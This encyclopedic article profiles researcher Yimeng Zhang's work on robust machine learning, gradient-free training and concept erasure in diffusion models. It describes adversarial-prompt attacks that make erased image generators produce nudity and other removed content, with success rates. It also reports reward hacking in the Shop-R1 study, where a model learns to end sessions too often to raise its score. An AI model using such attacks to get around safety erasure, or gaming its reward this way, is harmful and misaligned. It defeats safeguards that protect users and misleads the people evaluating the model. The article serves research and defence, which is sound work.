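# Yimeng Zhang: research on robust machine learning and concept erasure in image generators

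## Education, collaborators and the move to Amazon

Yimeng Zhang, who also uses the first name Damon, is a computer scientist who works on making machine-learning models more efficient to train and run, and harder to attack. Zhang received a PhD from Michigan State University in 2025 and then joined Amazon. Zhang's best-known result in AI safety is that a small, calculated change to the text prompt can make an image generator produce unsafe content it was trained to forget (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *To Generate or Not?*).

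The generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt, until an image remains. They learn to do this from a very large collection of pictures, and pick up nudity and copyrighted material in the process. Retraining a model on a cleaner collection takes a lot of time and computing power. Machine unlearning takes less of both because it changes the trained model to remove the influence of chosen data or concepts, without retraining from scratch. Concept erasure is machine unlearning applied to a diffusion model to stop it producing a chosen subject, style or object, and the result is called an erased model.

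To test erased models, Zhang and colleagues adapted a technique from older work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output, and an adversarial prompt is a text prompt altered in the same way. The difficulty of finding one depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's internal parameters to calculate which alteration works best, while one with black-box access has only inputs and outputs. The 2023 attack was white-box, and an earlier paper of Zhang's addressed the black-box case from the defender's side.

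### From Sheffield to Michigan State

Zhang trained as an electrical engineer. According to Zhang's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), Zhang studied for a first degree at the University of Sheffield in England from September 2015 to July 2018, then for a master's at Columbia University in New York from August 2018 to December 2019. Columbia awarded the degree in 2020. Two papers from that year, one on synthesising video and one on reconstructing images from compressed measurements, are unrelated to safety.

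Zhang began a doctorate in computer science at Michigan State in January 2021, supervised by Sijia Liu. According to Liu's curriculum vitae, Liu joined the faculty that same month after three years as a researcher at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, so Zhang must have been one of Liu's first students at Michigan State. Liu has since become a Red Cedar Distinguished Professor, according to the university's faculty page, *Sijia Liu*.

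Liu's group is called OPTML, short for "optimization and trustworthy machine learning", and much of Zhang's published work fits one or the other of those subjects. The group's stated long-term objective is "Making AI systems scalable and trustworthy". It reasons that a system such as a self-driving car has to be safe before it is deployed, and that models and datasets are outgrowing existing training methods. Liu lists five representative papers on trustworthiness, including the 2023 study of erased models, and five on scale, including DeepZero, a method Zhang helped to develop for training networks without access to their internals. Liu's grants also cover both subjects. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation funded a project on gradient-free optimisation, which estimates the direction of improvement from changes in a model's output, and Amazon funded one on machine unlearning in generative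 AI.

On a personal home page, Zhang writes that the research "centers on enhancing the efficiency of machine learning from multiple perspectives", including the choice of training data, the design of the model and ways of adapting a model by changing only a few of its parameters. Zhang then describes safety as "a key aspect" of the work, with a focus on robustness against adversarial attacks. The papers listed there fit this description. Eight of the nineteen deal with attacks, defences or unlearning, and Zhang is first or joint first author of three of those: the black-box defence, the 2023 erasure study and AdvUnlearn, a training method meant to keep concepts erased. The projects behind the last two ran from May 2023 to May 2024, so the work Zhang is best known for in AI safety took about a year of a doctorate otherwise spent largely on efficiency.

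Jinghan Jia, joint first author of the erasure study, co-authored eight of the nineteen papers. Jiancheng Liu and Aochuan Chen, also Sijia Liu's students, are repeat co-authors, as is Mingyi Hong, a collaborator from outside the group. Xin Chen and Ke Ding, of Intel's applied machine-learning team, co-authored both erasure papers that Zhang led.

Yimeng Zhang is easily confused with another co-author, Yihua Zhang, because citations shorten both names to "Y. Zhang". Yihua Zhang, a member of the same group, took a first degree in mechanical engineering and began a doctorate at Michigan State in 2022, according to Yihua Zhang's *CV*. Yihua Zhang led UnlearnCanvas, a dataset for testing concept erasure on artistic styles, and a benchmark of gradient-free methods for fine-tuning language models. Yimeng Zhang is a co-author of both.

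Yimeng Zhang also worked on two projects that extend unlearning from images to language models. SOUL (2024), which Jia led, makes a language model unlearn using a second-order optimiser, which considers the curvature of the training objective as well as its slope. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), by Yiwei Chen and colleagues, is about detecting from a language model's outputs whether it has undergone unlearning.

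### Video search at Intel and group portraits at ByteDance

Zhang worked with companies through much of the doctorate, starting with Intel, where Xin Chen supervised a project on video search from May to December 2022. The task, called temporal video grounding, is to predict when an event described in a sentence starts and ends in a long video. The most accurate systems at the time used three-dimensional convolutional networks, which capture motion by processing several frames together. These networks require a lot of computation, so most researchers ran them once in advance and saved the results. As a result, the part of the system that processes the video could not be trained alongside the part that processes the sentence. Two-dimensional networks, which process one frame at a time, require far less computation but do not capture motion.

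Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Text-Visual Prompting for Efficient 2D Temporal Video Grounding*, tried to make up for the loss by adding learned patterns to the input. Their system samples a fixed number of frames from the video and adds a pattern to each one. The pattern depends on the frame's position in the sequence but is the same for every video. The system also adds learned values to the numerical representation of the sentence. Training first adjusts the patterns while the network stays fixed, then fixes the patterns and adjusts the network.

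The team also had to fix the training objective. The usual one is 1 minus the ratio of the overlap between the predicted and true intervals to their union. If the intervals do not touch, this equals 1 however far apart they are, so it gives no indication of which way to move the prediction. Zhang and colleagues added penalties for the distance between the midpoints and the difference in length. With both changes, they report improvements for two-dimensional methods of 9.79% on Charades-STA, a collection of 6,672 videos averaging about half a minute, and 30.77% on a second benchmark, ActivityNet Captions. The system runs five times faster than the three-dimensional methods, with accuracy that the team claims is competitive.

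This work resembles the safety research. The paper defines its patterns as optimised perturbations of the input, which also describes adversarial examples, except that these patterns are optimised to help the model rather than to work against it. In May 2023, Zhang's collaboration with Intel, supervised by Xin Chen and Liu, turned to diffusion models with erased concepts, and Zhang began optimising a few fragments of text instead.

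From May to November 2024, Zhang was an intern under Tiancheng Zhi at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Zhang worked on using diffusion models to generate a single picture of several people from photographs supplied by a user, with each person in a chosen place. Existing methods tended to blend or swap the faces. One of them, OMG, avoids some of this by first generating a scene with anonymous people and then painting each person in separately, but the second stage can be inconsistent with the first, and the running time grows with every person added.

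*ID-Patch* (Zhang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) links each face to its position in the image by encoding it as a coloured square, similar to a QR code. A face-recognition network reduces each photograph to 512 numbers. The system converts these numbers into a square, 64 pixels on a side, and places it on a blank canvas where the tip of that person's nose should go. ControlNet, an add-on that steers a diffusion model, uses the canvas as its guide image. The squares are enough to keep people distinct but give a poor likeness, so the system also converts the same 512 numbers into extra "words" and appends them to the text prompt to supply facial detail.

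When Zhang and colleagues trained both parts together, the model put most of the information about identity into the extra words, and the squares for different people looked nearly alike. They therefore trained in two stages, first with the squares alone, which forced the squares to become distinctive, and then with the words added.

They tested ID-Patch on 600 identities and 40 scene designs of one to eight faces. The generated face was closest to the right person's photograph in 95.8% of cases, compared with 92.6% for OMG and 86.2% for InstantFamily. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, ID-Patch scored 0.751 for likeness, OMG 0.644 and InstantFamily 0.683. ID-Patch took 9.69 seconds to generate a picture, about the same as InstantFamily, while OMG took 84.83. The comparison with InstantFamily may be slightly less reliable because its code was not public, so the team built and trained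 their own version. ID-Patch appeared in 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

### Predicting shoppers at Amazon

According to Zhang's home page in January 2026, Zhang was an Applied Scientist at Amazon in Santa Clara, California, working on multimodal AI agents, which are programs that act on text and images together. Two 2025 papers from this period list Michigan State as Zhang's affiliation, and one also lists Amazon.

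That first paper, *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trains a language model to predict what an online shopper will do next. The aim is to imitate shoppers, including when they give up and leave, whereas most work on web agents gives the program a goal and measures whether it reaches it. At each step the model receives a simplified version of the web pages visited so far and the shopper's earlier actions. It must then write a short reason and choose one of three actions: submit a search, click on something, or end the session by closing the browser. The data come from 52,137 real shopping sessions.

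The standard way to train such a model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded examples. The recordings contain no reasons for the shoppers' actions, so Zhang and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generate a plausible reason for each one. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favour those that earn a higher score, called the reward. The obvious reward is one point for exactly matching what the shopper did and zero otherwise. This gives very little guidance, because a web page may offer thousands of things to click on and the model almost never names the right one. Ending the session requires no such choice, so it is the only action the model can get entirely right by guessing the type of action. A model trained on exact matches alone soon learns to end sessions far too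 often. This is an example of reward hacking, the AI-safety term for raising the score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure.

Shop-R1 replaces the single point with a graded reward:

- Any answer in the required format earns 0.5.
- The right type of action earns 0.3, whichever of the three it is.
- A correct choice to click or search earns another 0.2 for filling in the details at all.
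- If the button's name or the search text is close enough to the real one, the model earns that similarity (at most 1) multiplied by 1,000.

Another small reward favours reasons that the model writes with high confidence. Confidence is a proxy for quality here, since nobody knows the shopper's true reasons. The multiplication matters most because a correct termination can earn at most the flat 0.3 for its type, while a correctly named button earns about a thousand, so ending every session no longer earns the most reward.

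The headline result is that the model's prediction matched the shopper's action exactly in 27.72% of cases, against 16.76% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Both figures are for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with three billion parameters. Broken down by type of action, the gain looks rather different:

| Training | Click | Search | Terminate | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.93% | 3.84% | 49.80% | 16.76% |
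| Fine-tuning, then all-or-nothing reward | 8.12% | 3.25% | 45.51% | 16.55% |
| Shop-R1 | 7.39% | 7.53% | 81.84% | 27.72% |

Most of the improvement comes from the easy action, closing the browser. The figures in the table imply that this action makes up about 27% of the test steps and accounts for roughly four fifths of the gain. A program that only closed the browser would score about 27%, less than a percentage point below Shop-R1. The exact-match figure is therefore weak evidence on whether the graded reward prevents reward hacking, as it was designed to do.

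Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by removing one part of the method at a time. Without the multiplication by 1,000, exact-match accuracy was 27.83%, slightly higher than with it, but the F1 score for action types, which falls when a model rarely predicts some of them, dropped from 31.28% to 11.70%. Going back to an all-or-nothing reward for actions, with the other parts in place, gave almost the same pattern. In both cases the model rarely did anything but end the session. So the graded reward keeps the model clicking and searching, though the model still names the right button or search text less than one time in twelve. The graded reward worked much less well in the smallest model they tried, which had half a billion parameters. That model also reached 27.72% accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it did so almost entirely by predicting the end of the session too often.

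The exact-match measure is also somewhat at odds with the paper's aim. Zhang and colleagues write that human behaviour is not deterministic and that the goal is to learn the tendencies of real shoppers, not a single correct action. Exact match tests for a single correct action, so a model could have the tendencies right and still miss most individual clicks. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Outsiders may find it hard to check because the project page for *Shop-R1* (2026) lists both the code and the dataset as under legal review.

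Shop-R1 had only the text of a page, while a shopper also sees its pictures and the size of its buttons. In the second paper, *See, Think, Act*, Zhang, Gesi and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of graded reward to a model that also receives a screenshot. They used a smaller public dataset of 692 sessions from 51 people, with typing, clicking and scrolling as the three actions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Exact-match accuracy rose from 38.44% with text alone to 44.57% with text and screenshot. Accuracy on the type of action barely changed, from 57.27% to 57.86%, which suggests that the screenshot helps the model predict where shoppers will click or what they will type, more than whether they will click or type. The benefit depended on training, since adding the screenshot before any fine-tuning lowered the same model's accuracy from 6.41% to 2.81%.

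## Defending and training models without access to their internals

Most defences against adversarial examples require the defender to look inside a model and retrain it. The owner may refuse, because someone who knows a model's parameters can sometimes reconstruct its training data. Earlier researchers had trained their defence on a surrogate, a similar model that they could open, but choosing a good surrogate requires knowing what sort of model the owner has. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) asked whether a defender could protect an image classifier just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Their paper, *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, was a spotlight at ICLR 2022 and the first main result of Zhang's doctorate.

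### Denoised smoothing and its certificate

Zhang and colleagues started from denoised smoothing, a 2020 method that puts a trained noise remover in front of an unchanged classifier. The system makes many copies of an input picture, adds different random noise to each, cleans them, and outputs the label the classifier gives most often. A small adversarial alteration to the picture can shift the label counts only by a limited amount, so if the most common label is far enough ahead, no alteration below a certain size can change the output. This size, called the certified radius, grows with the label's lead.

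The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one number by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3 of the usual 255 brightness levels. Certified accuracy at 0.5 is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a certified radius above 0.5. The guarantee covers the whole voting system, not the classifier alone, and it does not cover larger changes, such as rotating the picture.

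The noise remover is trained to meet two objectives: a cleaned picture should resemble the original, and the classifier should give the same answer for both. Training for the second objective requires the classifier's gradient, a list of how fast its output changes with each number in the picture. A black-box classifier does not provide its gradient, so the defender has to estimate it by altering the input slightly and observing how the output changes.

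There are two standard estimates. One averages over q random directions:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ (d/μ) [ℓ(w + μuᵢ) − ℓ(w)] uᵢ, for i from 1 to q

The other alters one number at a time:

ĝ = Σ (1/μ) [ℓ(w + μeᵢ) − ℓ(w)] eᵢ, for i from 1 to d

Here w is the input, a list of d numbers, and ℓ is the loss that training tries to reduce. The step μ is small (0.005 in these experiments), uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, and eᵢ changes only the i-th number. The coordinate method is accurate but needs 3,072 altered inputs for every CIFAR-10 picture at every training step. The random method works with any number of directions, q, and Zhang and colleagues used at most 192. But the variance of its estimate grows roughly as d/q, which is 16 with 192 directions, so noise hides much of the information.

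The random method failed badly when applied directly. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 5.06%, compared with 30.22% for white-box denoised smoothing. Standard accuracy, measured on unaltered pictures, fell from 71.80% to 44.81%.

### Estimating in a smaller space

The remedy was an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses a picture and a decoder network that rebuilds it. Zhang and colleagues trained one to compress each picture's 3,072 numbers into 192. They then froze the decoder and treated it as part of the black box, but kept the encoder trainable along with the noise remover. The combined black box has 192 inputs, so the coordinate method needs only 192 altered inputs per picture. They called the system ZO-AE-DS, for zeroth-order autoencoder-based denoised smoothing.

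The results on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110 classifier, show how much each change contributed:

| Defence | Access | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | White-box | 71.80% | 51.74% | 30.22% |
| The same with autoencoder | White-box | 75.97% | 59.12% | 38.50% |
| Denoised smoothing, 192 random directions | Black-box | 44.81% | 19.16% | 5.06% |
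| ZO-AE-DS, 192 random directions | Black-box | 63.13% | 45.69% | 27.84% |
| ZO-AE-DS, 192 coordinates | Black-box | 72.23% | 54.87% | 35.50% |

At radius 0.25 (64/255), certified accuracy rose from 19.16% to 54.87%. About three quarters of that gain came from the autoencoder alone and the rest from switching to coordinate-wise gradient estimates. The final system also beats white-box denoised smoothing, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is because the autoencoder itself smooths the classifier. White-box training with the same autoencoder does better still, so the result does not show that estimated gradients are better than exact ones.

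Training the noise remover from scratch gave 54.87% at radius 0.25, while first training it on noise removal alone gave 42.61%, apparently because it then got stuck in a poor solution. Halving the compressed size to 96 numbers, which would halve the queries, lost only about one point in the white-box version, the only one tested. The defence also worked for a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from partial measurements. It cut the reconstruction error under an attack of size 1 from 0.346 to 0.164, but raised the error on clean inputs from 0.112 to 0.141.

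The autoencoder worked less well on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, it had to compress each image by a factor of about 130. Standard accuracy was 63.60%, compared with 89.33% for white-box denoised smoothing. Using exact gradients with the same autoencoder raised accuracy only to 71.07%, so most of the loss came from the compression.

The defence is also slow to train. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training pictures took about 29 minutes on one GPU, compared with one minute for the white-box method. The full training takes 600 passes, or about twelve days. Each pass uses 192 altered inputs for each of the 50,000 training pictures, so the full training would send the classifier nearly six billion queries. Researchers who run the "black box" on their own machine can do this, but a defender who pays the owner for each query hardly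 could.

### DeepZero

The 2022 defence estimated gradients only for the compressed picture. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of estimate in *DeepZero* to train a whole network from random starting weights. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, works backwards through the network's layers, so it is unavailable when, for example, part of the system is a physical simulator or someone else's online service.

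In the formulas, d is now the number of weights, which is about 270,000 for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Chen and colleagues nevertheless chose the coordinate method. On very small networks it roughly matched ordinary training, while random directions did clearly worse even with the same number of queries. The coordinate method was also faster, taking about 16 seconds per estimate on a network of 12,610 weights, compared with about 40 for random directions, mainly because the random method has to generate and apply a change to every weight for each query.

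To reduce the number of queries, DeepZero estimates the gradient for only some of the weights at a time. It adapts GraSP, a pruning method that scores each weight before training by how much its removal would affect the gradient:

S = −θ ⊙ (Hg)

Here θ is the list of weights, g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry. DeepZero obtains Hg from queries alone by estimating the gradient at two nearby points and dividing the difference between the estimates by the step size. A rough estimate is enough because only the ranking of the scores matters.

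DeepZero uses the scores to decide what proportion of each layer to update, then repeatedly draws a new random set of weights in those proportions. Low-scoring weights stay in the model, so every weight can still be trained. Each update leaves out 90% of the weights, so it needs about 27,000 queries instead of 270,000. Changing a weight in a late layer does not affect the layers before it, so the program reuses their results, which halves the running time. The queries are independent, so the program can also save time by spreading them over many GPUs.

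ResNet-20 trained this way reached 86.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best gradient-free result that Chen and colleagues knew of. The closest figure they report for ordinary training is about six points higher, at roughly 92.7%, for networks with 10% of their weights removed. They also report that DeepZero outperforms ordinary training of a network with 90% of its weights removed. This seems to conflict with their appendix, which lists 88.55% for such a network, though the two experiments may have used different training schedules. The DeepZero run took about 50 hours on four V100 GPUs, with 50 passes of about an hour each, which is long for such a small network.

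Chen and colleagues then returned to the black-box defence without the autoencoder. On the ten-class ImageNet subset, with the same 1,152 queries per estimate, standard accuracy rose from 63.60% to 86.02% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43.13% to 61.80%. White-box denoised smoothing reached 89.33% and 68.87%. The improvement is large, but it is not really evidence that gradient-free training scales, because they used it only on the noise remover's last layer. They had first trained the noise remover without the classifier and found that the pruning scores kept almost nothing outside its first and last layers. They did not report how the noise remover performed before the gradient-free step, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the queries.

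Chen and colleagues write in the paper that they did not intend to solve the problem of training networks "at any scale", and they list the high number of queries as a general limitation of gradient-free methods.

### Gradient-free training since DeepZero

Most later work has applied gradient-free training to fine-tuning language models, where training starts from a model that is already good. The main attraction is that it uses less memory, because backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every layer. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yihua Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that Yimeng Zhang co-authored, measured the memory needed to fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B. The basic gradient-free method used 64 GB, and the simplest method that uses backpropagation used 148 GB. *DistZO2* (2025) reports that gradient-free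 systems could fine-tune models of up to 175 billion parameters with 18 GB of GPU memory by keeping much of the model in the computer's main memory.

The accuracy gap between gradient-free and ordinary training depends on the task. In the benchmark, the two approaches were about level on COPA, a test of simple cause and effect, with 87% and 88% for OPT-13B. On WinoGrande, a harder test of common sense, the basic gradient-free method scored 62.6%, while ordinary methods scored 66.9% to 68.9%. The gradient-free runs also took 20,000 steps, against 625 for ordinary training, so they were much slower overall even though each step was faster.

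Part of the success may come from how researchers phrase the task. To classify a film review, they add "It was" and have the model predict either "terrible" or "great", which resembles the word prediction it learned in pretraining. Without this template, the gradient-free method in the benchmark dropped from 89.4% to 79.2%, while ordinary training lost only 0.1 points. But on a second task, ordinary training lost 9.5 points and the gradient-free method 8.3, so the benchmark gives mixed evidence that gradient-free training depends more on the template. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested four gradient-free methods on a newer model and found that most lost a lot of accuracy without the template and that their ranking changed. They want researchers to report results with and without it.

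Training from scratch has progressed more slowly. *Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports 74.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network on which DeepZero reached 64.1%, but this is not comparable with the ResNet-20 result. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a small language model built entirely from 8-bit integers and trained by testing many altered copies of it.

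Researchers disagree about whether such methods can ever train large models. Critics point to the variance, which grows with the number of weights. Liu and colleagues, most of them from Zhang's former group, answer that gradient-free training is "underexplored, not underpowered". They attribute the problem to altering all the weights at once, and recommend searching a much smaller set of directions and designing computer systems around the method.

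In later experiments, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, divided a language model into parts and trained each on its own data with its own loss, so that changes to one part added no noise to the estimates for another. A two-part model with 8.44 million parameters, trained for about 150 GPU-hours, had a prediction error of 1.76 nats per byte, compared with 2.00 to 2.11 for undivided models. Using 1,024 random directions per update instead of 64 did not help the undivided model. These results support the view that design matters, but the model is tiny for a language model, at only about thirty times the size of DeepZero's ResNet-20.

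The basic method failed at a larger scale. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, used it to try to train a 355-million-parameter model from scratch. The loss stuck near 8.5, while ordinary training got below 3.0 in the same number of steps. This happened because a single estimate gives almost no guidance in a model this large. The expected alignment between a random direction and the true gradient is about √(2/(πd)) for d weights, where 1 is perfect alignment, or roughly 0.00004 for this model. DeepZero's coordinate method would avoid the randomness, but it would need some 35 million queries per update even with 90% of the weights left out.

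Ma and colleagues altered all the weights at once, the design that Liu's group criticises, so their failure does not rule out better designs. They did find another use for the noisy estimates, combining them with ordinary training. Ordinary training supplied the direction of each update, and gradient-free queries supplied the curvature, which determines how far to move each weight. With this method, a 770-million-parameter model reached the ordinary method's final loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5. The queries are meant to run on otherwise idle machines, but Ma and colleagues only emulated those machines in the experiment.

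## Testing whether erased concepts stay erased

A simple way to stop an image generator from showing nudity is to check its pictures and block the unsafe ones. The first release of Stable Diffusion, the open diffusion model behind most of this research, came with such a filter, but Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that anyone could switch it off because the code and parameters were public. For version 2.0, the developers filtered explicit pictures out of the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU hours. Gandikota and colleagues gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

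Concept erasure changes the model itself, unlike a filter. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

In an erasure study released in October 2023 and presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested claims of this kind. They agreed that filters are no real solution, because a filter leaves the model's abilities unchanged. But they objected that researchers had checked erasure mainly with ordinary prompts. People who study image classifiers judge robustness by searching for the worst case, and Zhang and colleagues wanted erased models held to the same standard.

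### How ESD steers a model away from a concept

A diffusion model learns by predicting noise. Training takes a picture with its caption c, compresses the picture, and adds random noise ε. The amount of noise depends on a step number t, and the result is a noisy version z_t. The model, whose parameters are θ, receives z_t, c and t and predicts the noise. Training reduces the average squared error:

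L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖² ]

When the model generates a picture, the prompt takes the place of the caption, so it influences every prediction.

ESD uses a frozen copy of the original model, θ*, as a teacher. The copy predicts the noise in a half-finished picture x_t twice, once with the name of the unwanted concept and once with no text. The difference between the predictions is what the name contributes. ESD then trains the new model to move the opposite way when it receives the name:

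ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

The number η sets how hard to push. ESD needs no training data because the model generates the half-finished pictures itself, and 1,000 updates are enough. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and is suited to erasing artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

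The formula specifies the model's behaviour only for c, the description of the concept used in training. Testing is the only way to find out whether the erasure also works for other wordings.

### The 2023 tests

Zhang and colleagues tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though not every method on every task. The methods were ESD, Forget-Me-Not (FMN), Ablating Concepts (AC), Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers the model during generation without changing its parameters.

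Zhang and colleagues took 142 prompts for nudity, 756 for violence and 727 for illegal activity from the I2P dataset to test unsafe content. They also used 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style and 50 for each of four objects: church, parachute, garbage truck and tench, a freshwater fish. They then altered each prompt slightly, using an automatic search with white-box access to the erased model.

Image classifiers decided whether the erased content had come back. The style classifier chooses among 129 styles, and Zhang and colleagues counted both the cases where Van Gogh was its first choice (top-1) and those where he was among its first three (top-3). The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the erased model produces the erased content. It includes prompts that needed no alteration, so it has to be read beside the rate without an attack. These are the results for ESD, with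 those of P4D, a similar method that another team developed at the same time:

| Erased from the model | No attack | P4D | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| Violence | 27.12% | 80.56% | 80.82% |
| Illegal activity | 30.99% | 85.83% | 85.01% |
| Van Gogh, top-1 | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh, top-3 | 16% | 78% | 76% |
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
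| Tench | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |

Zhang's search and P4D are about equally effective, since a gap of two percentage points is a single prompt out of 50. The clearer advantage of Zhang's search is that it took roughly a quarter less computing time per prompt than P4D, which runs the original model alongside the erased one.

Most of the other methods did worse than ESD. UCE still produced Van Gogh's style for 62% of the unaltered prompts, and the search raised this to 94%. For the four objects, FMN's rates rose from 40–52% to 96–100%. Zhang and colleagues describe ESD as more robust than SLD on unsafe content, but their figures support this only for nudity. For violence, the search succeeded in 62.57% of cases against SLD and 80.82% against ESD.

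Some of these rates overstate the attack's effect because they include prompts that already worked without it. For nudity, 29 of the 142 prompts got past ESD unaltered. The search succeeded with 79 of the remaining 113, or 70%, which is still a serious failure for ESD. The attack success rate for nudity against FMN was 97.89%, but 88.03% of the prompts had succeeded with no attack, so the high rate is mostly due to FMN's failure to erase nudity.

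### How far the result reaches

The search needs the model's weights, so its success matters most directly for models whose owners publish them. This success contradicts the claim that ESD remains effective even when users have the weights. The practical harm is small for Stable Diffusion 1.4, since anyone who wants the erased content can download the original model. The harm would be larger for a developer who released only the erased version and relied on the erasure.

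A user who reaches a model through a website can neither run this search nor remove the provider's filter. But one of the study's side experiments suggests that much of the weakness does not depend on white-box access. When Zhang and colleagues added random text to the nudity prompts, with as many attempts as the search had, ESD's rate rose from 20.42% to 57.75%, two thirds of the rise that the search achieved. Random text requires only repeated attempts, which a provider can limit.

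The researchers also tested the prompts they had found on ESD against other models. FMN had already failed on 88.03% of the unaltered prompts, so the attack's 81.69% success rate against it is not strong evidence that the attack carries over. On FMN versions of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, the prompts succeeded in 39.44% and 49.30% of cases, but the study gives no rates for unaltered prompts on those models. It therefore does not establish how well its prompts would work on a model whose internals the attacker cannot access.

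The classifiers add some uncertainty, especially for style. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Yihua Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier trained on WikiArt, the painting collection that Yimeng Zhang's team had also used for its style classifier. It correctly identified the style of 85.4% of real paintings but only 56.7% of generated ones, though some of the generated images may have been poor imitations. The unsafe categories are also loose. One of the 2023 study's examples of a successful attack in the illegal-activity category shows a police arrest.

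The same classifier judged pictures from the altered and unaltered prompts, so a constant error would not explain the rise. False alarms could still inflate the search's success rate, because it makes many attempts at each prompt. If a classifier wrongly flagged one picture in a hundred, at random, a set of twenty would contain at least one false alarm about 18% of the time. That could distort the smaller figures, such as the 24% for garbage trucks, but hardly the 76.05% for nudity. Chance variation between runs also seems too small to matter for the nudity figure. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) repeated its tests on unsafe content five times and found standard deviations below 3% for every method.

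### UnlearnCanvas

The 2023 study covers one style and four objects and does not measure what else a model loses during erasure. UnlearnCanvas, which Yimeng Zhang co-authored, covers 60 styles and 20 objects. Zhang and colleagues took 20 photographs of each object and used a commercial service to redo every photograph in every style. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a style classifier on the results. The classifier recognises the styles in generated pictures with 98% accuracy. They then used nine methods to erase one concept at a time. Their seven measures include how often the concept disappears, how well other styles and objects survive, and how much computing time erasure takes.

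ESD and UCE both removed styles about 98% of the time, but UCE did far more damage to other concepts. After ESD erased a style, the classifier still recognised the other styles in 80.97% of pictures and the objects in 93.96%. After UCE, these figures were 60.22% and 47.71%. When ESD was used to erase an object instead, the figures fell to 55.78% for other objects and 44.23% for styles.

Erasing a narrower target, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, caused more problems. When Yihua Zhang and colleagues used ESD to erase such combinations of object and style, the erasure succeeded 91.42% of the time. But the model could then produce the same style with other objects in only 4.88% of cases, and the same object in other styles in 14.72%.

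They also ran the 2023 search against all nine methods. Some methods had erased concepts successfully more than 90% of the time, but under attack every method's success rate fell below 60%. UCE's fell from above 90% to below 50%. They also erased six styles one after another, and some of the styles erased early began to return without any attack. They concluded that the model had kept some of the information.

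### Removal or concealment

The 2023 result supports the same conclusion. A slightly altered prompt is far too short to specify what a parachute looks like, so a model that draws one in response must still contain most of the information it needs. The argument is weaker for nudity and painting styles, which a model might assemble from related concepts that were not erased. *AEGIS* (2026), which still measures robustness with Zhang's search, supports the idea that such relations matter by reporting that erasing a single instance of a concept does not remove all the information about that concept.

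Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure might work. It might redirect the model when the prompt names the concept, leaving the knowledge in place, or it might make pictures of the concept unlikely under any input. They erased ten objects and three styles with seven methods, then tried to bring them back. Their attempts included Zhang's search, textual inversion (which learns a new artificial "word" for the concept), adding extra random noise during generation, and letting the original model do the first 5 of 50 denoising steps before the erased model takes over. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, its accuracy on unrelated concepts.

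| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Zhang's search | Textual inversion | Extra noise | Original model starts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
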